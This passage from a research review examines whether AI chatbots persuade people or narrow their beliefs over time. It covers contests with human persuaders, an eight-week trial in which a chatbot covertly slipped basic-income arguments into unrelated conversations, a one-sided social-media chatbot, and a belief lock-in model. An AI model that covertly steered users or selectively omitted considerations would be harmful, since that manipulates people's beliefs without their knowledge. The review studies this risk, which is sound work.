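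This seriously challenges the idea that facts account for most of the persuasion. But the conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Chen and colleagues rated how prominent sources and numbers were from 1 to 5, and a message can contain many checkable claims without citing anyone. They also warn that models may have urged action mainly when people were already starting to agree.

### Contests with human experts

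Researchers at AISI and the University of Oxford next tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), they paired 6,923 people with human or AI persuaders for text conversations, without telling them which they had. The first three of the four experiments covered ten British policy issues.

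| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards, they made 54% more checkable claims, but that was only 1.6 more per conversation, and their improvement was not statistically significant.

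The AI's main advantage was volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor. People were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were wrong.

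The limit changed the length, speed and content of the replies together, so we can't tell whether the number of claims alone made the difference. The setting also favoured the AI in some ways, because the human persuaders were talking to strangers and could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. A resident might give more weight to a neighbour's two sentences about the reservoir than to a chatbot's thirty claims.

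AI was also better than professional canvassers at persuading people to donate. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence. However, a change of opinion is a poor guide to what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI raised petition signing by as much as 19.7 percentage points, but found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour.

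### How long the effect lasts

After a month, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect in the *Science* experiments remained, as did about a third of the effect in the election study. In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants from the contest with human experts about the same issues again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People whom the AI had asked for a donation were no more generous than the control group four and a half months later.

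An effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. But about 85% of it had faded, which is evidence against the idea that a single conversation captures anyone. The small remainder could still matter if people had such conversations often and each one had a lasting effect. An eight-week field experiment has since tested this possibility.

### When tailoring and dialogue add nothing

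Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found smaller effects and no benefit from conversation. In May 2024, they had GPT-4 argue against about 3,700 Americans' views on immigration or politics in the classroom. Some people read a generic message, and others read one tailored to their background and opinions. A third group had a six-turn debate with the model, and a fourth had a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique in which the interviewer helps people find their own reasons to change.

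Most of these approaches moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points, and none was clearly better than the generic message. The motivational interview was often the weakest and had no significant effect on views about immigration. People who moved towards the other side's position didn't usually come to respect their opponents more.

The result on tailoring fits the *Science* experiments, since Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 to 2 points and would have missed a gain of 0.4. The result on conversation is harder to reconcile with the 2.9 points that dialogue added in the *Science* experiments. The best explanation may be that the core arguments were largely the same in every condition, which Argyle and colleagues checked in order to isolate the effect of interaction. If conversation persuades mainly because it gives a model room for more facts, it should add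 little when the arguments stay the same. The weak effect of the motivational interview also fits this explanation, since the model brought no new information to it. But the conversations also lasted a few minutes at most, and GPT-4 was an older model.

### Lower confidence and better knowledge

An AI may be better at making people doubt their views than at making them surer. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people in which GPT-4 was instructed either to strengthen or to weaken participants' views on issues such as housing and immigration. GPT-4 reduced their confidence for up to 21 days but showed no sign of increasing it. Sevi and Mekik's *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, apparently a later version of the same research, puts the loss of confidence at about 4 percentage points. It concludes more cautiously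 that GPT-4 reduced confidence "more reliably" than it increased it.

People who are already sure of something can't become much surer, which may explain part of the difference. The result could mean either a lower or a higher risk of epistemic capture. A resident who becomes less certain about the reservoir may look for other views, or may start to rely on the assistant to settle the matter.

Using a chatbot for research does not seem to leave people misinformed, though it is also reasonable to doubt its facts. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, had 1,147 people in the UK research two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy) with either a chatbot or a search engine. Participants rated true and false statements about all four topics before and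 after the research. On the topics they had researched, both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, by almost exactly the same amount. The chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for the search engine users.

In further trials with 1,711 people, GPT-4o was told either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction changed people's beliefs more than the ordinary version did. This is surprising given the *Science* experiments, which used the same family of models. The model may have had less control over the conversation because participants had a research task and were asking the questions. The trials also measured a different outcome, and a one-sided case made of true statements could change someone's position on immigration without making them believe anything false.

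This is good evidence against the fear that chatbots misinform people, at least for those models and topics. It is much weaker evidence about capture, because Luettgau and colleagues chose the statements and so tested whether people could judge points they were given. A resident could pass such a test on the reservoir and still never think of the leaking mains. AISI's summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, mentions the worry that chatbots will narrow voters' perspectives, but the trials did not measure that.

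### Who chooses the facts

A model that persuades by supplying many facts also determines which facts get discussed. Rand told Waldron that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the typical chatbot wrote 614 words and the typical participant wrote 68, so about nine-tenths of the text came from the model.

A theory of public opinion shows how this could work. In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller proposed that people do not carry around a fixed opinion on most issues. When someone asks, they draw on whichever considerations come to mind and answer according to the balance. Suppose a resident can think of three reasons for the reservoir and three against, which puts them at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. A chatbot gives them twenty reasons in favour, and they remember three. Six of the nine considerations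 in their mind now favour the reservoir:

position = considerations in favour ÷ all considerations in mind = 6 ÷ 9 = 67%

The resident has moved 17 points, although the chatbot has not disputed any of their objections or said anything false. If it had given them three memorable reasons on each side, they would still be at 50. On this account, facts persuade people partly by changing what they attend to, and a survey of positions would detect that change only when the chatbot's selection of facts favored one side.

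This is an inference, because the persuasion experiments measured people's positions, not which considerations they had in mind. Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims persuade more. Each claim might add a little weight. A larger number might make it more likely that one of them convinces a particular person. Or people might take the number itself as a sign that the case is strong, as someone might be impressed by a long bibliography without reading it. The first two would probably leave new considerations in people's minds, but with the third, a resident could move 10 points without remembering any facts.

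Existing knowledge gives some protection here too. AI's lead over the human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue, and 5.4 among those who knew more. In the reservoir example, someone who started with ten reasons on each side would move only to 57% after hearing the same three new reasons.

The experiments also told the models to persuade people, an instruction that an ordinary assistant does not have. Someone who asks a neutral question will usually get facts on both sides, so the push in one direction should be much weaker. But the assistant still chooses the facts and can supply them faster than anyone can check them. Not every shift in opinion is harmful. A resident who learns that the town's wells will run dry has a good reason to change their mind. Whether an assistant has misled them depends on what they would have concluded with all the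 relevant facts and time to think.

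## Does the influence build up over weeks of ordinary use?

Most of the opinion change from a single conversation fades, but someone who uses an assistant every day could be influenced again before the last effect has worn off. The best test so far found little sign of this buildup. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against people's views on one policy, and this changed their views about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation did. This is good evidence against epistemic capture by a company that quietly promotes a topic of its choosing, but much weaker evidence against influence through how an assistant frames the topics users raise.

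### How repeated influence could add up

Whether small effects accumulate depends on how much of each one remains when the next arrives. If every encounter with an argument adds the same amount, and the same share of the total fades in between, the total rises towards a ceiling:

ceiling = effect of one encounter ÷ (1 − share remaining at the next encounter)

Suppose one encounter shifts a person's opinion by 0.05 SD and 40% of that shift remains after a month, roughly the share Hackenburg and colleagues found for persuasive conversations. With one encounter a month, the total shift would never exceed 0.05 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.08 SD. With one a week, about 80% would remain each time, and the limit would be 0.05 ÷ 0.2, or 0.25 SD. The limit is so much higher because less of the shift fades between encounters. Real opinions are less regular, since people may tire of an argument or come to believe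 it because it sounds familiar.

### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot platform so they could control its instructions. It offered web search, voice conversations, file uploads and a personalised news digest, and it ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another assistant could bring a "handoff document" that assistant wrote about their preferences. The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled.

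Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to the platform through paid weekly tasks, such as planning a trip or checking political claims. Their average trust in the chatbot rose slightly over this period, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active participants to three groups and, for the next eight weeks, paid everyone $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

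| Group | People | Chatbot during the eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Hidden instruction to argue against the user's view | Unrelated topic |
| Overt persuasion | 632 | Ordinary | One conversation arguing against the user's view |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | Unrelated topic |

An AI persuades overtly when it argues openly for a position in a conversation about that topic, and covertly when it slips arguments into conversations about other things. The topic here was universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money. AI companies might also have a reason to promote it.

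The model's hidden instruction was to add "one or two sentences" for or against basic income when a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation. It could do so at most once per conversation, and only where the point fitted naturally. Someone who asked how to budget after losing a job, for example, might get ordinary advice followed by a remark that a basic income would soften such shocks. If a remark in the closing paragraph of a reply looked forced, a second model removed the paragraph before the user saw it.

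To measure opinions, the researchers asked whether the government should provide a basic income, whether it should pay all adult citizens about $1,500 a month, and whether everyone should be guaranteed enough to live on. Participants answered the first question every week. In the final survey, they answered all three before and after the chat.

### Eight weeks against one conversation

After the eight weeks, covert persuasion had moved opinions by 0.034 SD (margin of error from about zero to 0.069), while one overt conversation moved them by 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41). Velez and colleagues also treated the $1,500 payment as if it were a ballot proposal. Covert persuasion shifted support for it by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the overt conversation shifted it by 21 points.

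The weekly surveys showed no clear growth. The differences between the covert group and the others ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, and none was statistically significant. But each weekly figure is based on a single question and has a margin of error of nearly 0.04 SD, so a slow rise to 0.034 SD would have been hard to detect.

The covert group also had little repeated exposure whose effects could show up in the surveys. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the group to encounter basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic story to everyone's news digest and conversation suggestions to the homepage, and the share reached 60% by week eight. Even so, the chatbot raised the policy in only about 3.4% of the group's 92,308 conversations, or roughly 2.2 conversations per person over the eight weeks.

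### Few openings and weak arguments

The average of 0.034 SD includes the 40% of people who never encountered the topic. Dividing by the share who did gives a rough effect per exposed person:

0.034 ÷ 0.60 = 0.057, or about 0.06 SD

This assumes that the hidden instruction had no effect on anyone who did not encounter basic income, which is plausible. Velez and colleagues made a stricter calculation that counts only people to whom the chatbot argued its assigned side. Among those who answered the final survey, the instruction raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 SD per person who received the argument.

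That is still less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. The shortage of openings therefore explains only about a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and the weakness of the arguments people received explains the remaining factor of about five. The chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chats. The version that argued against basic income also tended to concede the policy's benefits first.

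The effect may be weak partly because it fades. It was 0.099 SD among people who had a suitable conversation within 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had one within the previous week. This is what one would expect if the effect of a passing remark wears off within days, but it is only a hint because nobody randomised the timing of the conversations.

People who gave the chatbot more openings to raise the topic were not persuaded more. Velez and colleagues used participants' earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, yet the effect was no larger in the first group. This is some evidence against accumulation, but even the first group averaged fewer than two brief arguments in eight weeks,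 so the experiment can't show what one argument a day would do.

### When users were already on the topic

Earlier in the summer, the researchers used the same platform for a side test on social media and mental health. This test resembles epistemic capture more closely than the main experiment does, because the chatbot chose which considerations to raise on a topic users were already discussing.

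For about a week during the familiarisation period, half the participants had a chatbot that emphasised the benefits of social media. Its instructions were not to mention harms unprompted and to steer web searches towards evidence of benefits. The other half had a version that gave benefits and harms equal weight. The researchers paid people to discuss the subject, so low exposure was much less of a problem.

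Across five questions, the one-sided version moved opinions by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD, and for several weeks after that it was between 0.06 and 0.08 SD. By the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, it had shrunk to 0.03 SD and was no longer distinguishable from zero. One week of selective answers therefore affected opinions for over a month, but not permanently.

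The effect varied by question, which the average doesn't show. People with the one-sided chatbot were 0.18 SD less inclined to agree that heavy use harms young people's mental health, and 0.19 SD less inclined to think that scientists agree social media is harmful. Their overall view of whether it does more good than harm moved by only 0.07 SD. The effect on beliefs about scientists also lasted longest, at about 0.1 SD for roughly eight weeks. So the chatbot changed people's beliefs about the evidence more than their overall conclusion, and a survey measuring only the conclusion would have missed most of the effect.

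The comparison can't show which version caused the difference. The one-sided chatbot may have made harms seem less serious, or the balanced one may have reminded people of them. Under either explanation, people's beliefs about harms depended on whether the chatbot brought them up. The test was not preregistered.

### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because those experiments guarantee a persuasive conversation that would rarely happen otherwise. On their platform, abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations, immigration in 0.3%, and that autumn's midterm elections in about 0.7%. They also cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude.

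Covert persuasion also had a downside for the platform. People in the covert group were 0.13 SD more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 0.12 SD more likely to call it biased. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. However, they trusted it as much as the others and sent about as many messages during the experiment.

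The conclusion is convincing for a company that wants to promote one policy in secret, though comparing the covert effect of 0.034 SD with the overt effect of 0.36 SD exaggerates the gap, because the researchers measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation. If the overt effect faded as fast as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, it would be about 0.13 to 0.15 SD after a month, still roughly four times the covert effect. If it faded as much as the AI's effect in the contests with human experts, about 0.05 SD would remain after five to ten months. That is close to the covert effect at the end of the eight weeks, though the covert effect would presumably fade too. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later to measure how long both effects lasted, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

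The experiment covered a single policy and used a deliberately restrained instruction. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on issues where people have firmer views. They also acknowledge that a determined company could train a model to be more persuasive or have it draw on biased sources, neither of which they tested. A company whose model argued more often or more forcefully would probably get a larger effect, but it would also be easier to catch.

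The conclusion is much harder to extend to epistemic capture. The covert chatbot's main obstacle was that people were talking about something else. An assistant that leaves leaking mains out of an answer about a reservoir doesn't face that obstacle, because the resident has raised the topic and every answer has to select what to include. If the assistant habitually leaves out the same considerations, everyone who asks about the topic is exposed to the omission.

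The experiment also could not detect this sort of influence. The covert and control groups used the same models, with the same habits of selection and emphasis, so any effect of those habits on people's thinking over the 12 weeks occurred in both groups and canceled out when the groups were compared. The researchers measured participants' positions but not the considerations they weighed, so a participant could have started to judge every welfare policy by its effect on automation without changing any of the three answers.

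### What the homepage changes suggest

The digest story and the suggested topics may have influenced what people discussed more than the hidden instruction did. Before the researchers added them, about 32 more people a week were encountering basic income. The researchers estimated that, at that pace, reaching the same share of the group would have taken another 11 weeks. The suggestions covered economic and financial subjects in general, and people could ignore them.

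This fits ByteDance's experience that personalised opening suggestions get many more clicks. It also suggests that a company could steer topics through its homepage without changing how the model answers. But all three groups got the same homepage, so this comparison of earlier and later weeks was not randomised. Economic news or the approach of the midterms might also have led people to talk more about money in September.

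Giving everyone the same homepage made sense for testing the hidden instruction because it kept the groups comparable. But it also means the experiment can't show whether the suggestions made the economy seem more important to users, because any such effect would have been the same in every group. Showing the suggestions to a random half of users, then asking everyone to name the country's most important problems, would test agenda-setting more directly than anything in the experiment.

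### Does the range of topics shrink?

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a large field experiment in which AI answers led *Washington Post* readers to read about more subjects. If assistants narrowed attention in ordinary use, people might instead read about fewer. For 38 days in October and November 2024, the newspaper showed some readers who searched its site an AI answer, with links to up to five of its articles, above the normal results. Other readers got only the normal results. The analysis covered the records of 37,561 readers.

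They calculated an "effective number of topics" for each reader. Someone who divides their reading equally among four topics scores 4, and someone who reads mostly about one of the four scores less. The average rose from 4.58 without AI answers to 5.55 with them. Readers also had more in common, since the share who received information on the most widely read topics rose from 37% to 55%.

However, for these figures Lee and colleagues counted an AI answer as read if it appeared on the screen, and inferred its topics from the articles it cited. When they counted only the articles people opened, the range of topics per reader did not differ significantly. They also did not examine what the answers left out, and they warn that summaries may omit qualifications or hide disagreement. A reader could therefore see more topics but only one framing of each. The experiment compared totals for the whole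 period, so it does not show whether the difference grew with use.

Evidence from observational studies of chatbot use is mixed. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) finds that individual users brought a wider range of topics to ChatGPT over time, including more sensitive ones such as mental health, and treats this as a possible sign of growing trust and dependence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that the heaviest users' conversations lose conceptual diversity.

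People can also cover many topics while exploring each one less. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) compared people who used ChatGPT to learn about a subject with people who used Google. The ChatGPT users tended to start with specific, personally relevant questions instead of an overview. They also reported sorting information by criteria such as credibility less often (43 occasions compared with 125), although the study is qualitative and these counts are only a rough guide. Someone who starts with a narrow question about their own water bill may never come across the dispute over the mains.

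### Beliefs and reliance after repeated use

Only a few other studies have followed people's beliefs through repeated conversations. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults talked with one of four models once a week for four weeks about climate change, math anxiety, or health misinformation. After each conversation, they rated how much it had changed their opinion and wrote at least 50 words about their current thoughts on the topic. Researchers could use these texts to see whether the considerations people raised came to resemble the model's, evidence that the basic income experiment lacks.

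*Talk2AI* is a poor guide to ordinary use, though. The models had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the user's first message and never to let the user change the subject. Every participant talked to a model, so there is no comparison group without AI. The final dataset includes only 29% of the 2,644 people who registered, and those who stayed for four weeks may have been unusually interested or patient.

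Repeated use might also weaken people's ability to correct an assistant. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake over a month. Talking to a persuasive chatbot improved their judgements by 21% on average while they had its help. But their unaided performance on new items was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start. This result is worrying, but the study was small, and people may have put in less effort by the end.

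There is stronger evidence that people's preference for AI as a source grows with use. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.) The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation. The preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned personal topics and by 9.5 among those who chose their own, but hardly changed among those assigned impersonal ones.

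Reliance could therefore grow even if opinions don't change, at least for personal matters, and this doesn't seem to require much personalisation. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. Changes in how competent and useful they found it, and how close they felt to it, came more from repeated use than from personalisation. None of this shows that people would also stop consulting other sources about a bus lane or an election. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a three-week study of 1,400 people, also focused on social outcomes, such as whether participants preferred AI to humans for personal advice.

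These studies add AI conversations to people's lives and wait for something to change, so effects that take months or years are expensive to study. A quicker method is to take the assistant away from people who already depend on it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from more than thirty AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. Those who went without for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 SD relative to the others. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI.

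The benefit was larger for people who had had a ChatGPT account longer, but it did not depend on how much time they spent with AI each day. That would make sense if habits build up over months, although early adopters differ from later ones in other ways.

Zhao and colleagues did not measure political beliefs or priorities, but the same design could. Participants would list everything they thought relevant to a local dispute before and after the two weeks. If they named new considerations that assistants usually leave out, their ordinary use had probably been narrowing their view. Unchanged lists would be harder to interpret, because either the assistant had never narrowed their view or two weeks was too short for them to recover.

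## Can small individual effects narrow the beliefs of a whole population?

In theory they can, in two ways. AI models could learn people's beliefs and feed them back to the same people, or AI could edit the messages people send one another. Mathematical models and simulations show how either process might turn small effects into large ones. Evidence from real use is mixed for the feedback loop, and there is none yet for editing.

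### A loop that counts the same evidence twice

Suppose some residents tell an assistant that their town needs a reservoir because demand for water is rising. The developer trains the next version partly on such conversations, and it mentions rising demand more readily. The residents take this as independent confirmation, although nobody has measured the town's water use. They repeat the point more confidently, and the developer trains the following version partly on those conversations too.

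Tianyi Alex Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. One AI and a number of people try to estimate the same unknown quantity, such as the share of water that leaks from the mains. In every round, each person takes a measurement that is right on average but includes some random error. They also hear the AI's estimate, which the AI has formed from what everyone believes. The model uses these symbols:

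- N is the number of agents, meaning one AI and N − 1 people.
- μ is the true value of the quantity.
- λ1 is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief.
- λ2 is the weight each person gives to the AI's belief.

A weight of 0 means ignoring the other party, and 1 means counting its stated confidence in full. At 0.1, the listener counts a tenth of it. The trust matrix records all these weights, with each row showing one party's trust in the others. With three people (N = 4), it looks like this:

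| | AI | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0 | λ1 | λ1 | λ1 |
| Person 1 | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 3 | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros between people mean that they never talk to one another. Confidence in the model is 1 divided by the variance of an estimate, and it changes in each round as follows:

confidence = confidence from own measurements + (trust matrix × everyone's confidence in the previous round)

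The last term is an echo of earlier rounds, and everything depends on whether it grows or fades. Suppose the AI has confidence a and every person has confidence b. The AI listens to N − 1 people, so its echo is (N − 1)λ1b, and each person's echo is λ2a. If the echo keeps the same proportions from round to round, the matrix multiplies both numbers by the same factor, η:

ηa = (N − 1)λ1b

ηb = λ2a

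The second equation gives a = ηb ÷ λ2. Putting this into the first gives:

η² = (N − 1)λ1λ2, so η = √((N − 1)λ1λ2)

This η is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. The echo grows if η is above 1 and fades if it is below 1, so the threshold is (N − 1)λ1λ2 = 1. With one AI and 100 people (N = 101), small differences in trust decide the outcome:

| Both weights | (N − 1)λ1λ2 | η | Size of an echo after 20 rounds |
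|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.8 | About 1% of the original |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.0 | Unchanged |
| 0.12 | 1.44 | 1.2 | About 38 times the original |

At 0.08, echoes die out while new measurements accumulate, and everyone's belief approaches the truth. At 0.12, confidence based on the earliest measurements grows exponentially, while confidence from people's own new measurements grows only linearly, so later evidence soon has almost no effect. When Qiu and colleagues ran the model 15 times with (N − 1)λ1λ2 set to 1.1, the group settled on a wrong value every time. At exactly 1, beliefs still moved towards the truth, but people were too confident in them.

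### How much the model proves

The theorem shows that above the threshold the group is certain to end up wrong, but "wrong" here means only "not exactly μ", and the group could end up very close. With 100 people whose errors are independent, the final belief is roughly an average of their early measurements. If a typical measurement is off by 10 percentage points, an average of 100 is typically off by about 1. The town would be nearly right about its leaks but far too confident. For serious harm, people would also have to share an error at the start, or the facts would have to change later. For example, if the water company repaired the mains, the town's belief would hardly move.

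The loop works only if people don't notice the double counting. Each person in the model assumes that the AI has not learned from them. This is plausible for most users, but someone who treated the AI's answer as a summary of what other people think would discount it. The AI also has to absorb its users' beliefs. Training on ratings teaches it which answers people like, and those only partly reflect what people believe about the reservoir.

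The assumption that the AI gives each person the same weight, however large the group, is harder to defend. With a million people, weights of just 0.001 would reach the threshold, because 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 1. If the AI instead divided a total weight of 1 among all of them, λ1 would be 1 ÷ (N − 1) and the threshold would become λ2 = 1. Lock-in would then occur only if people trusted the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a private discussion with five friends.

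They also argue that personalised AI would merely replace one big echo chamber with many small ones. But in their model, personalisation makes lock-in much harder. For one person with a private AI, N − 1 is 1, so lock-in would require at least one of the two to trust the other more than itself.

Nobody in the model checks facts. Qiu and colleagues accept that fact-checking could pull a population away from lock-in, as could abilities that AI acquires without learning from people, but they leave open how strongly. People in the model can pass on confidence but cannot ask each other for reasons, so letting them talk to one another would not help. Any trust this adds to the matrix can only raise η or leave it unchanged. At a real public meeting, one resident who has read the water company's annual report could change the discussion.

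The last assumption matters most for epistemic capture. Everyone in the model estimates the same number, so they already agree on what to ask. A resident who has never thought about leaks has no estimate of them, right or wrong. The model may be too optimistic because its people keep measuring no matter what the AI tells them, while real people rarely investigate a question they have stopped asking.

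*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) reaches a related result from a different starting point. It models people who form beliefs by averaging those of their contacts, and finds that an AI that updates quickly on current beliefs reinforces their distortions. This suggests that both the speed of retraining and the amount of trust matter.

### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with opinions on a topic from Reddit's debate forum r/ChangeMyView. The four topics included whether falling populations are good for young people and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court after her second cancer diagnosis. The same model played an "authority" that read the group's beliefs and gave each person an opinion. Each person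 then updated their own belief.

Opinions became less varied on all four topics. They were measured on a scale from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end. In the Ginsburg run, opinions started in two camps, with an overall average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, almost everyone was near 0.9. In each of eight runs, the group ended near 0.9 or 0.1.

Some of this came from the instructions, which told the simulated people that the authority had expertise and that they themselves were keen to learn. The instructions also barred them from answering that an issue is complex and required an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words, which left little room for a moderate view. One simulated person, whose assigned trust in the authority was only "slightly elevated", thought Ginsburg's pride had ruined her legacy. After hearing that her decision showed resilience, this person immediately agreed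 that it was justified.

Real people don't behave like this, and language models are poor at imitating them. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 people in the UK who read Reddit comments on three topics. The models changed their simulated opinions more often than the people did, but by less each time. They were also neutral too often and failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them. Research cited in *More Is Not More* (2026) finds that language models in a group tend to seek consensus unless told otherwise. The simulated town might therefore have converged even without an authority, so a version without one would have been a useful comparison.

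Groups that include both people and AI may behave differently from AI-only groups. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI agents revised stories in a network. The AI-only groups lost diversity, while groups that included people balanced creativity and diversity better.

### What the ChatGPT logs show

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users held with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 through a free website in 2023 and 2024. They reasoned that if the loop exists, the ideas in users' messages should become less varied, and the decline should speed up whenever the site switches to a model trained on newer human data.

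They used a language model to extract concepts from the conversations and arranged 5.4 million of them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Two concepts are similar if a small branch contains both. The researchers compared random pairs and calculated:

diversity = 1 − log(average of tree size ÷ shared branch size) ÷ log(tree size)

A diversity score of 1 means the concepts are unrelated, and 0 means they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair shared a branch of 1,000 concepts, the diversity would be 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, which the researchers call value-laden.

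| Test | Result for value-laden concepts |
|---|---|
| Trend among GPT-4 users | Diversity fell |
| Trend among GPT-3.5-turbo users | Diversity rose |
| Change in trend at three version switches | Downward each time |
| Change for individual heavy users after switches | Downward, but not statistically significant (p = 0.07) |

The opposite trends for the two models don't fit the hypothesis well. People may have moved different kinds of work to each model, but the researchers don't think this fully explains the gap in value-laden concepts. The result for heavy users is also weak. Their estimated diversity fell on all six measures, but the change was statistically significant on only two.

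The version switches provide the best evidence, because most other influences on what people type change gradually and should not alter the trend on a particular date. But a new version differs from the old one in many ways, and it may attract more of certain tasks because it does them better, so a change at the switch can't show that training on users' beliefs was the cause. The conversations on this website may not have been in the training data, though the researchers argue that they resemble ChatGPT use in general. Use of the site was also changing. Information gathering fell from 22.7% to 11.3% of activity in the WildChat data, according to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026). Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped.

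No independent team seems to have repeated the version-switch test, and OpenAI has long since replaced the models involved. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026), an analysis of about 140,000 WildChat conversations from 7,955 users, points in a different direction. Each person soon settled into two to four ways of phrasing requests but kept bringing new tasks, and different users did not become more alike. When people moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they started experimenting with their wording again. The analysis shows that individuals can form habits without the group narrowing, but it covers how people ask rather than what they believe, so it doesn't refute the finding on value-laden concepts.

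Newer logs are also evidence against simple narrowing. The 300 participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* brought a wider range of topics to ChatGPT over time, and topic diversity on a standard index rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. But the share of conversations in which people followed at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. The study did not measure whether people's views on these topics became more alike.

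### When AI edits what people write to each other

AI could influence a whole population by changing what its users say to one another, even if it doesn't learn from them. Earlier experiments showed that slanted suggestions can change a writer's opinion, but a post edited by AI also reaches readers who never used it.

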